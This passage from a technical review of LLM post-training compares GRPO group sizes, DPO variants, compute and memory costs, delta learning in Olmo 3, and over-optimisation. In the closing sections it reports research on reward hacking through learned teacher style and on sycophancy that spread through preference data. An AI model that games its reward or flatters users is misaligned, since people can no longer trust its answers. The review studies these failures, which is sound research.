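| Starting model and training data | Before | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Hours, groups of 2 | Hours, groups of 16 |
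|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that groups of two retained 98.1% of the performance with 12.5% of the answers and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% figure overstates the benefit retained from training because it includes what the models could do beforehand. Based on the averages in the table, groups of two achieved about 94% of the improvement, which is still a good result for a fifth of the time.

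Wu and colleagues changed the number of problems per batch and the learning rate along with the group size. To keep 512 answers in every batch, they used 256 problems with groups of two and 32 with groups of sixteen. The runs with groups of two therefore made one eighth as many updates, and the researchers raised the learning rate for those runs eightfold to compensate. The results show that this whole configuration works, but not how much of the time saving would remain if only the group size changed.

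### Noise in small groups

Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and got less favourable results for groups of two. Groups of four gave higher accuracy than groups of two, and groups of eight were only slightly better than four. With groups of two, the training objective fluctuated more and the policy moved further from the reference model. Lian also tested DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, and found that with groups of two it performed poorly and produced unusually short answers.

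Differences in batch size may partly explain why these findings seem to conflict. Wu and colleagues show that the noise in an update depends on the total number of answers in the batch, and they added problems to make up for the smaller groups. Lian reports that larger groups made each step more expensive, which suggests that the small-group runs had fewer answers per update. If so, the extra noise in those runs came at least partly from smaller batches. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so neither rules out some effect of group size itself.

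### Hard problems

If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers gives no signal with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. The table gives this probability in percent.

| Chance of solving the problem | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.0 | 85.1 |
| 5% | 90.5 | 44.0 |
| 20% | 68.0 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 50.0 | less than 0.1 |

A group of sixteen uses eight times as many answers as a group of two. At a 5% success rate, splitting sixteen answers into eight groups of two gives a 55% chance that at least one group is mixed, compared with 56% for a single group of sixteen. The large group does make fuller use of its answers, since a single success is compared with all fifteen failures instead of one.

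Wu and colleagues make the related argument that, for the same total number of answers, groups of two are at least as likely to find a correct one, because the policy can improve between groups. In their main experiment, however, the totals differed. Over ten passes through the data, each problem got 20 answers with groups of two and 160 with groups of sixteen. For a problem with a constant 5% success rate, the chance of getting at least one group with both correct and incorrect answers is 63% with groups of two and over 99.9% with groups of sixteen.

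Neither group size was consistently better on hard problems. The R1-distilled model solved 46.8% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 32 attempts when trained with groups of two, and 56.4% with groups of sixteen, a difference of about three problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH, groups of two did better, with 38.9% compared with 34.2%.

Group size also changes how much hard problems count. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to problems that the model rarely or almost always solves, but not in groups of two, where every group with one right and one wrong answer is scaled by the same constant. By Bay and Yearick's formula, in groups of two a problem with a 5% success rate has on average 19% of the weight of a problem with a 50% rate. In groups of sixteen, it has 32%. Getting within 5% of the update that a very large group would give takes a group of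 69 answers for the harder problem and 11 for the easier one.

Bay and Yearick also applied their formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. Groups of eight would give no signal 44% of the time, either because the problem is too hard or because it is too easy. They tested their predictions about training in a simulation in which each problem was a single adjustable probability, so they did not test whether a language model learns more from larger groups on hard problems.

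One remedy is to replace groups that give no signal. Wu and colleagues found that groups of two with such resampling outperformed ordinary groups of sixteen in a longer run on MATH, and took less time. Lian found that resampling with groups of eight did not improve accuracy and made each step take over 25% longer. In the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) estimates that groups of two train about four times faster, but warns against them when the model solves fewer than 10% of its problems; at exactly 10%, both answers in a group fail 81% of the time.

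### Hybrids of GRPO and DPO

*AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) adds a DPO term to GRPO. From each group, it takes every pair of answers whose rewards differ by more than a set margin and treats the one with the higher reward as chosen. The added term is the DPO loss on these pairs, with log-probabilities averaged over tokens. The method adjusts the term's weight during training to keep its share of the total loss roughly constant. It requires no extra answers or preference labels.

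They trained three models on GSM8K with groups of eight answers per question. The table gives single-answer accuracy in percent, with GRPO first and AMIR-GRPO second.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.6 / 83.4 | 90.4 / 90.2 | 86.2 / 86.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.8 / 2.1 | 4.2 / 5.8 | 3.7 / 5.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 26.4 / 27.0 | 36.2 / 36.4 | 22.2 / 22.7 |
| AMC23 | 30.9 / 32.8 | 45.0 / 47.8 | 29.4 / 35.0 |
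| LiveMathBench | 19.0 / 23.1 | 27.4 / 30.2 | 13.9 / 15.8 |

The method made no real difference on GSM8K but improved results on all the other benchmarks. The gains on AIME were less than one problem out of 30. The gains on LiveMathBench were larger, with the 3-billion-parameter model's chance of solving a problem in four attempts rising from 27.3% to 39.2%.

Yari and Koto explain the improvement by saying that GRPO reduces a rich set of comparisons to one number per answer. This explanation doesn't hold for right-or-wrong rewards, because the GRPO update is already a sum over all pairs. Their rewards also covered the answer's format and the accuracy of the model's stated confidence, so two correct answers could form a pair, but the comparisons still come entirely from the rewards that GRPO already uses. A likelier explanation is that the DPO term gives more weight to pairs that the policy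 ranks in the wrong order. Yari and Koto also expect the term to penalise long failures more strongly, but it averages log-probabilities over tokens, so each token of a long failure still counts for less, as in GRPO. The best β for the DPO term varied with the model and the benchmark, so the method adds a setting that needs tuning.

Li, Lan and Qi use the contrast differently. When their method updates the policy on a correct solution, it puts incorrect solutions to the same problem into the prompt, and it does the reverse for incorrect solutions. The trained model answers without these added solutions. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points on Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. The method doesn't generate any more answers, but the model has to process more text during training. Four incorrect solutions of 2,000 tokens each would add 8,000 tokens to an update on one correct solution.

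### Networks held in memory

Standard PPO needs four networks, which Oakland University's teaching page *GRPO* lists as the policy, value, reference and reward models. The other methods omit some of these, and what each omission saves depends on whether the omitted network is trained or frozen.

A frozen network usually takes 2 bytes per weight, or 14 GB for 7 billion parameters. A network in training needs about 16 bytes per weight with the Adam optimiser: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two running averages. For 7 billion parameters, that is about 112 GB. The table uses these figures and assumes that every network has 7 billion parameters.

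| Method | Trained | Frozen | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, value model | reference model, reward model | 252 |
| GRPO with a reward model | policy | reference model, reward model | 140 |
| GRPO with a checker | policy | reference model | 126 |
| DPO | policy | reference model | 126 |
| SimPO or ORPO | policy | none | 112 |

Most of the memory saving comes from removing the value model, which both DPO and GRPO do. Removing the reference model, the main memory advantage of SimPO and ORPO, saves another 11%. DPO can save the same amount by storing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance, and GRPO can by setting the KL penalty to zero. DPO therefore has no inherent memory advantage over GRPO with a checker.

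These totals exclude the intermediate results that a network stores to compute gradients, whose size grows with the length of the text. They also exclude the memory used to generate answers. Online methods often keep a second copy of the policy in software designed for fast generation, and a cache for every answer in progress. Offline DPO needs neither during training, because its training data is generated beforehand.

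Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Yari and Koto used, reduces all these figures. It freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so only those matrices need gradients and optimiser data. Switching them off restores the starting model, which can serve as the reference model without a second copy.

### Generation and gradient computation

Iterative DPO doesn't necessarily generate fewer solutions than GRPO. The total depends on the number of samples per problem and the number of rounds. In the iterative DPO method of Pang and colleagues, the model writes 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems, which makes about 225,000 per round and 900,000 over four rounds. In the GRPO experiments by Wu and colleagues, the model generated 1.2 million solutions over the whole run with groups of sixteen, and 150,000 with groups of two.

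GRPO computes gradients on every answer in a mixed group, usually once or a few times, while DPO computes them only on the answers that end up in pairs. With one pair per problem, DPO would use at most 15,000 of the 225,000 answers, or 7%. Pang and colleagues formed ten pairs per problem, so one pass covered about 115,000 answers, including some repeats.

By a common approximation, generating a token takes two arithmetic operations per weight and training on it takes six. DPO takes another two per weight to run the reference model. If all solutions are equally long, one pass through those pairs takes about twice as much arithmetic as generating the 225,000 solutions. Generation can take longer, though, because a model generates tokens one after another but processes all the tokens of a finished answer at once in training. Generation often leaves much of the hardware's arithmetic capacity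 idle while weights move in and out of memory.

In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), each round took 2 to 2.5 hours for sampling and about one hour for training, so sampling took roughly 70% of the time. Roitman puts the share at 60% for GRPO. A loss function that needs less compute can reduce only the remaining 30 to 40%.

Offline and semi-online DPO have a practical advantage over strictly online training because they can use stored data, which lets generation run separately from training, on different machines if necessary. In strictly online training, an update cannot start until every answer in the batch is complete, so one very long chain of thought can hold up hundreds of short ones.

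Search multiplies the amount of text a model must generate. Labelling a ten-step solution as Math-Shepherd does takes 80 completions. These are on average about half as long as a full solution, so they take about as much compute as generating 40 solutions. Labelling all 225,000 solutions this way would take about as much compute as generating 9 million more. Tree-GRPO avoids some of this generation by letting several attempts share their first steps.

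### Iterative DPO on a single GPU

Tu and colleagues tested whether iterative DPO could match reinforcement learning on a small budget. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on pairs of its own solutions, labelled by checking the final answers. After several rounds, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 33.3% to 48.2%. The published models trained with PRIME and PURE, two reinforcement learning methods, averaged 46.0% and 47.7%. Two of the benchmarks, AIME and AMC, contain only 30 and 40 problems, so differences this small can come from a few problems.

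Tu and colleagues' DPO training takes two to three days on a single GPU. The reinforcement learning models in the comparison were trained on several GPUs, and a model trained on data from tree search used far more. Tu and colleagues conclude that DPO is a cost-effective alternative for groups with limited resources. Their results show that a small laboratory can afford DPO, but the comparison doesn't establish that DPO is more efficient than GRPO, because the published models differ in training data and training time.

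The timings from Wu and colleagues suggest that the gap in efficiency may be small. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. On MATH, GRPO took 9.3 hours, or 74 GPU-hours, with groups of sixteen and 19 GPU-hours with groups of two. Iterative DPO's two to three days on one GPU is 48 to 72 GPU-hours, which is close to ordinary GRPO and well above GRPO with groups of two, though the comparison is rough because the hardware and settings differ. Ji and colleagues matched sampling budgets, but they compared tree-shaped attempts with separate ones within reinforcement learning. None of these studies compared DPO and GRPO on the same model with the same amount of compute.

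## Preference training in released reasoning models

Developers can use both DPO and reinforcement learning to train the same model. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 Think with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and released it in late 2025 with its data, code and intermediate checkpoints. It also published the model's scores after every stage, which makes it unusually easy to see what a DPO stage contributes.

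### Olmo 3 Think's preference pairs

The SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning written mainly by the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. When the developers continued SFT of a 7-billion-parameter development version on answers from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model, its scores fell. They then paired the same answers with answers from Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in that family, and trained with DPO. The table gives the results in percent.

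| | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 |
| Further SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO, Qwen3-32B's answers over Qwen3-0.6B's | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 |

This way of making pairs is called delta learning, after the difference in quality between the two answers. The larger model's answer is always the chosen one, even when it is wrong and the smaller model's is right, because no person, checker or judge compares the two. The method therefore has no reward model in the strict sense, though it needs a stronger model to write the chosen answers.

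The developers suspect that further SFT failed because Qwen3-32B's answers were worse than the SFT data the model had already seen. Qwen3-32B averages 83.2% on the same benchmarks, but its answers may still have been worse because they were filtered less strictly. The developers had checked much of the SFT data for correctness, but they filtered Qwen3-32B's answers only by topic and for mentions of other developers' models.

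The Olmo 3 team used the length-normalised form of DPO, which divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. Their β was 5, but for an answer of 8,000 tokens this comes to 0.000625 per token, 160 times smaller than the usual 0.1 in ordinary DPO. The learning rate for the 32-billion-parameter model was also very low, at 7 × 10⁻⁸, and the model saw each of its 200,000 pairs once. In tests on the non-reasoning version, Olmo 3 Instruct, scores on chat and logic puzzles peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME scores continued to rise beyond that.

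### Why a contrast can teach when imitation cannot

Suppose one model, with probabilities $p_C$, writes every chosen answer and another, with probabilities $p_R$, writes every rejected one. As Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, note while tracing a rise in Olmo 3 Instruct's sycophancy mostly to delta learning pairs, the reward that best explains such labels is $\log(p_C/p_R)$. Putting this reward into the formula for DPO's best policy gives

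$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the student solves a problem 60% of the time, the better teacher 50% and the worse teacher 20%, SFT on the better teacher's answers pulls the student down towards 50%. With β = 1, DPO multiplies the probability of a correct answer by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and that of a wrong one by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. After rescaling, the student solves the problem 86% of the time, more often than either teacher. Habits that the two teachers share cancel in the ratio, so the student doesn't pick them up.

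The formula also shows the risk. It amplifies every difference between the teachers, useful or not, and has no sense of when to stop.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, showed both effects with a trivial skill, writing sections with bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 such sections per answer. SFT on answers with three sections lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three sections and the rejected answer had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of sections gave 6.1.

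On real tasks the gains were much smaller. Training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9% to 64.3%. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7%, and preference training on reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2%.

Their largest experiment started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. In the original recipe, GPT-4o picked the best answers from a pool of strong models, and the labels cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts but took both answers in each preference pair from small models. Before DPO, the SFT model scored 76.0% on GSM8K and averaged 57.2% over eleven benchmarks.

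| Preference pairs | Chosen model's own GSM8K score | Student's GSM8K score after DPO | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 79.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 81.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 83.4 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 84.2 | 63.0 |

The first row is the most convincing, because the student gained almost four points from a teacher that scored ten points lower. The gain on MATH, from 31.2% to 42.6% with the third set of pairs, is weaker evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1% on MATH, so the student was learning from a much better model there.

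Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The student improved more as the quality gap widened, but the gains levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the student worse. The log-probabilities of both answers fell in these runs, which is a harmful form of likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was unlearning good behaviour because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

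They also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, where each model is a vector of weights and its accuracy depends on the angle between that vector and the true one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of these angles for the student, the better teacher and the worse one. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers' vectors, and it improves the student if

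$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, \omega$$

where $\omega$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. With cosines of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the student is right 70% of the time and the teachers 60% and 53%. The left side is 0.128, so training helps as long as $\omega$ is below 0.21. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so $\omega$ is close to zero for most pairs of teachers. Language models learn from much the same web text, however, and their errors may be less independent than this.

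When training Olmo 3 Instruct, the Olmo developers again found that the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers matters. They updated the Tülu 3 recipe with a better judge and newer models, but the new data did no better than their old preference data (55.4% on average against 55.5%). Nearly all the candidate answers were now good, so there was little contrast within the pairs. Adding answers from weak models and always using the worst answer as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4%. Delta learning pairs alone gave 57.6%, and both kinds of pairs together gave 60.4%.

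A large gap also reduces the amount of data needed. Lee and colleagues selected pairs by the difference in reasoning quality and found that as few as 1,000 consistently improved a model on tasks like those in training and on others.

### Scores after each stage

The table shows how both sizes of Olmo 3 Think scored as training progressed. OMEGA tests mathematics, ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, and IFBench measures how precisely a model follows instructions. All figures are percentages.

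| | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: final | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: first release | 32B: version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| OMEGA | 37.8 | 40.5 | 45.0 | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
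| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |

DPO contributed most to code and competition mathematics. On LiveCodeBench it accounts for 6.1 of the 7.7 points that the larger model gained between SFT and its first release. It slightly lowered instruction-following scores, which reinforcement learning then raised sharply. DPO's share of the gains also depends on how long reinforcement learning runs. Version 3.1 is the same model after 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 750, and by then reinforcement learning had added 7.4 points on AIME 2025, compared with 4.5 from DPO.

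DPO training took much less time than reinforcement learning. A full set of DPO runs at different learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run, not counting the time to generate the answers. The first reinforcement learning run took about five days, and the extension took another 21 days on 224 GPUs.

The developers ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model from both starting points to test whether DPO was worth keeping. The table gives percentage scores from single runs.

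| | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 45.8 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 48.6 |
| SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 50.2 |

The model trained with SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning had the highest average score. But reinforcement learning added 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 points directly after SFT, so the averages don't support the developers' claim that it yields greater improvements after DPO. The DPO version finished higher because it started reinforcement learning with a higher average. On OMEGA, which resembles some of the reinforcement learning problems, the versions with and without DPO finished about level. On chat, which reinforcement learning did not improve, the DPO version kept its lead.

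DPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. *Sequent-Prover*, which used a model's own solutions, found only a gain in reliability, perhaps because it lacked the answers from a stronger model that delta learning uses.

### Preferring shorter solutions

Larger models tend to write longer answers, so training on delta learning pairs also makes a model write more. For the chat part of Olmo 3 Instruct's data, the developers kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This made the model more concise and lowered its mathematics scores after DPO, but the concise version did better after reinforcement learning. The developers suspect that a concise model makes better use of the length limit on answers in that stage, which was 8,000 tokens for the smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model.

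Preference pairs can also target solution length directly. The usual method dates from Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2025. According to *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the chosen answer is the shortest correct solution to a problem, and the rejected answers are correct solutions at least 1.5 times as long and wrong solutions that are longer than the chosen one. DAST, a later method, sets a token budget based on each problem's difficulty and ranks solutions by how well they keep to it.

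Pan and colleagues argue that a solution with few tokens can still contain many small steps. The correct solution with the fewest tokens also had the fewest steps for only 34% of their training problems. ChainPrune is designed to reduce both tokens and steps. It samples 16 solutions per problem, splits them into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing to form a tree. It treats two steps as equivalent if their embeddings are similar and swapping one for the other doesn't make the model less certain about the text.

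Merging makes it possible to splice solutions together. Suppose one solution reaches an intermediate result in 10 steps and takes 30 more to finish, while another needs 25 steps to reach the same result but only 8 to finish. The spliced solution has 18 steps, fewer than either original. ChainPrune's chosen answer is a correct path that is short in both tokens and steps. A rejected answer is either wrong and longer, or correct with at least five more steps and 1.5 times as many tokens. Training uses the DPO loss with an NLL term.

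The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, followed by the average number of tokens in correct answers. Pan and colleagues reproduced the Kimi and DAST methods themselves.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC23 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.8 / 7,346 | 42.3 / 6,892 | 90.5 / 5,407 | 92.4 / 3,709 | 31.3 / 3,961 |
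| SFT on short solutions | 54.4 / 6,296 | 39.8 / 5,570 | 92.2 / 3,824 | 90.8 / 1,891 | 33.4 / 3,494 |
| Kimi k1.5's pairs | 51.3 / 6,144 | 38.3 / 5,292 | 86.9 / 4,265 | 90.4 / 2,777 | 17.0 / 1,953 |
| DAST | 53.8 / 6,909 | 40.6 / 6,595 | 88.9 / 4,774 | 91.8 / 3,264 | 32.2 / 3,370 |
| ChainPrune | 58.3 / 5,688 | 42.5 / 5,351 | 91.3 / 3,771 | 93.0 / 2,170 | 35.0 / 3,048 |

ChainPrune shortened the answers on every benchmark without lowering accuracy. Its accuracy gain on AIME 2024 is only about one problem out of 30. Averaging token counts over only the correct answers makes a method look more concise if it fails on hard problems, which probably explains part of the very low count for Kimi k1.5's pairs on LiveCodeBench. The comparison on MATH500 is fairer because Pan and colleagues also report the average over all answers there. ChainPrune lowered that average by 43%, from 4,621 tokens to 2,643.

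With Kimi k1.5's pairs, the number of steps on AIME 2024 rose from 253 to 306, although the token count fell. Pan and colleagues count a new step at every blank line, so the count partly reflects formatting. They also had three language models look for faulty and redundant steps on MATH500. ChainPrune reduced these by 58% and 66%, but it also halved the total number of steps, which accounts for much of the reduction.

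A further test suggests that most of the improvement in accuracy comes from the loss function rather than the spliced solutions. Adding the NLL term to training on Kimi k1.5's pairs raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 51.3% to 55.8% and on MATH500 from 90.4% to 92.8%. Training on DAST's pairs with DPO and the NLL term instead of SimPO gave 58.3% and 92.8%, practically the same as ChainPrune. Splicing mainly shortened the answers, to 2,170 tokens on MATH500 compared with 2,373 and 2,572 for the other two sets of pairs.

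Pan and colleagues use gradient entanglement to explain why the NLL term helps. They followed 1,000 preference pairs during training with plain DPO. Both solutions became less likely in 75.4% of cases and more likely in 21.2%. The chosen solution became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, in only 3.4% of cases, compared with 14.4% under SimPO.

Pairs of short and long solutions are especially prone to this, because they often contain the same reasoning and the longer one tends to have the larger gradient. The learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ was also about 60 times the one used for the smaller Olmo 3 Think, so the damage could build up more. The 3.4% figure therefore describes a difficult case and may not apply to DPO in general. A rise in both probabilities is less worrying here than usual, since many of the rejected solutions are correct.

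### DPO in developers' reports from 2026

Olmo 3 Think was unusual when it appeared because it included preference training. Its developers noted that most open reasoning models of the time skipped this stage, though SmolLM3 was an exception, with SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. Microsoft's Phi-4, which dates from 2024, used preference pairs built around pivotal tokens.

The 2026 reports suggest a further move away from DPO, where DeepSeek-V4, Solar Open 2, InfiX-V1, Muse Glimmer 30B and Rufus-Air all lack a separate DPO stage. Several of these pipelines end with distillation from specialist models. This may have taken over part of the role that delta learning has in Olmo 3, since both transfer ability from other models to a student that has finished SFT. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on the predecessor of Solar Open 2, describes reusing a model's output in another way,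 by adding successful solutions from preliminary reinforcement learning runs to the SFT data. Unlike DPO, this method does not use the failed attempts.

Some of these pipelines still use preferences. In Rufus-Air's final stage, Chang and colleagues used a judge's preferences as the reward. This stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%, and on its hard prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%.

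Six reports are a small sample, and leaving DPO out doesn't show that it wouldn't have helped. Chang and colleagues complain that even developers who publish their models' weights describe post-training thinly, without the details another team would need. For the leading closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, it is unclear from public information whether training includes a DPO-type stage.

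## Unintended effects on behaviour and on the stated reasoning

Preference training can change model behaviour that developers did not mean to change, and answers can get worse while the loss keeps falling. When training uses a reward model, the usual cause is over-optimisation against that model. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the answers of models trained with it can deteriorate in much the same way.

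### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the problem with two reward models. One stood in for human labellers and supplied the training labels for the other, which then guided the policy. With reinforcement learning, the first model's score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

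where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. With $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0.5, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and is back at its starting level by about 55.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same curve fits methods without a reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses at seven values of β. As the policy moved away from the reference model, its win rate (judged by GPT-4) rose and then fell. Loosely constrained runs often peaked after a quarter of the first pass through the data. The win rate fell less with IPO and with larger models. The shape of the curve is uncertain, because a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

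The usual training statistics didn't predict the decline. Among models of the same size, win rate had no clear relation to how accurately the implicit reward ranked the pairs. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers missing from the data, as in the earlier example of a policy that mostly misreads the question. A separate reward model can also score such answers wrongly, but in DPO the implicit reward and the policy are the same network, so the error directly changes what the model writes.

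*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) objects that this is overfitting to the training data, a different problem from exploiting a reward model. In its experiments, PPO severely over-optimised the reward and did worse than DPO. The causes differ, but in both cases a developer has to check the quality of new answers to know when to stop training.

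A stronger constraint may also help. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak and propose a one-line change to DPO based on the chi-squared divergence. This divergence averages the probability ratio minus one, whereas the KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm. An answer that has become 1,000 times as likely therefore counts as about 1,000, compared with 6.9 in the KL divergence. With this change, the data need to cover only one good policy, not every possible one. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that adding an SFT term to DPO gives a guarantee of the same kind, which is a theoretical argument for the NLL term.

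### The same decline in mathematics

On mathematics, quality is measured against known answers instead of by GPT-4's ratings. In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1, then applied DPO to 53,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. They chose the learning rates so that the first updates were about the same size.

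| β | Learning rate | Best MATH500 score (%) | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 80.9 | collapsed |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | 80.3 | stable |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 78.3 | stable |

In the collapse, the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect solutions fell sharply together. With the loosest constraint, the model solved about three more problems out of 500 than with the middle setting, which is a small gain for the risk. Xu and colleagues' own loss has no β and gives incorrect solutions less weight. It raised the average over five benchmarks from 45.8% after SFT to 49.5%.

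*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme failure in training the SFT version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model. The loss compared the average implicit reward of eight good answers with that of eight bad ones, as sorted by a reward model. Without an NLL term, the MATH500 score was 74.2% after 200 steps and zero by the end of training. With the term, the score peaked at 87.4% and ended at 85.8%. Ordinary DPO on single pairs did not collapse without the term, and ended at 80.0%.

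Stopping training early isn't always right. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025), one DPO model reached its best MATH score, 52.2%, after the last of five passes through the data.

### Learning the teachers' style

Delta learning, which always prefers the stronger model's answer, offers DPO an easy shortcut. If two models write all the answers, anything that distinguishes their styles also predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that a feature found in a share $p_c$ of chosen answers and $p_r$ of rejected ones predicts the label with accuracy

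$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 80% of the stronger model's answers use bold type and 30% of the weaker model's do, bold type alone identifies the chosen answer 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't weaken this signal.

Curci and colleagues rewrote the preference data for Olmo 2 1B using one pair of models at a time. On average over four benchmarks, the original data, which came from many models and a judge, had improved the SFT model by 4.8 points, while the rewritten data lowered its score by 0.1 points. But across the models they trained, the implicit reward separated preferred from rejected answers much more accurately on the single-pair data than on the original data. They call this reward hacking. On GSM8K, a classifier that used only formatting distinguished the two models' answers with an AUC of 83% for one pair and 100% for another.

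Drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average for three of the four models tested, but the averages remained well below those with judged data. These findings conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose best small-model pairs matched judged data, and with the gains from DPO in Olmo 3 Think. Curci and colleagues disabled long reasoning when generating the answers, so their results may not carry over to reasoning models. They also didn't retrain with the style differences removed, so they haven't proved that style caused the poor results.

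### How sycophancy passed through neutral data

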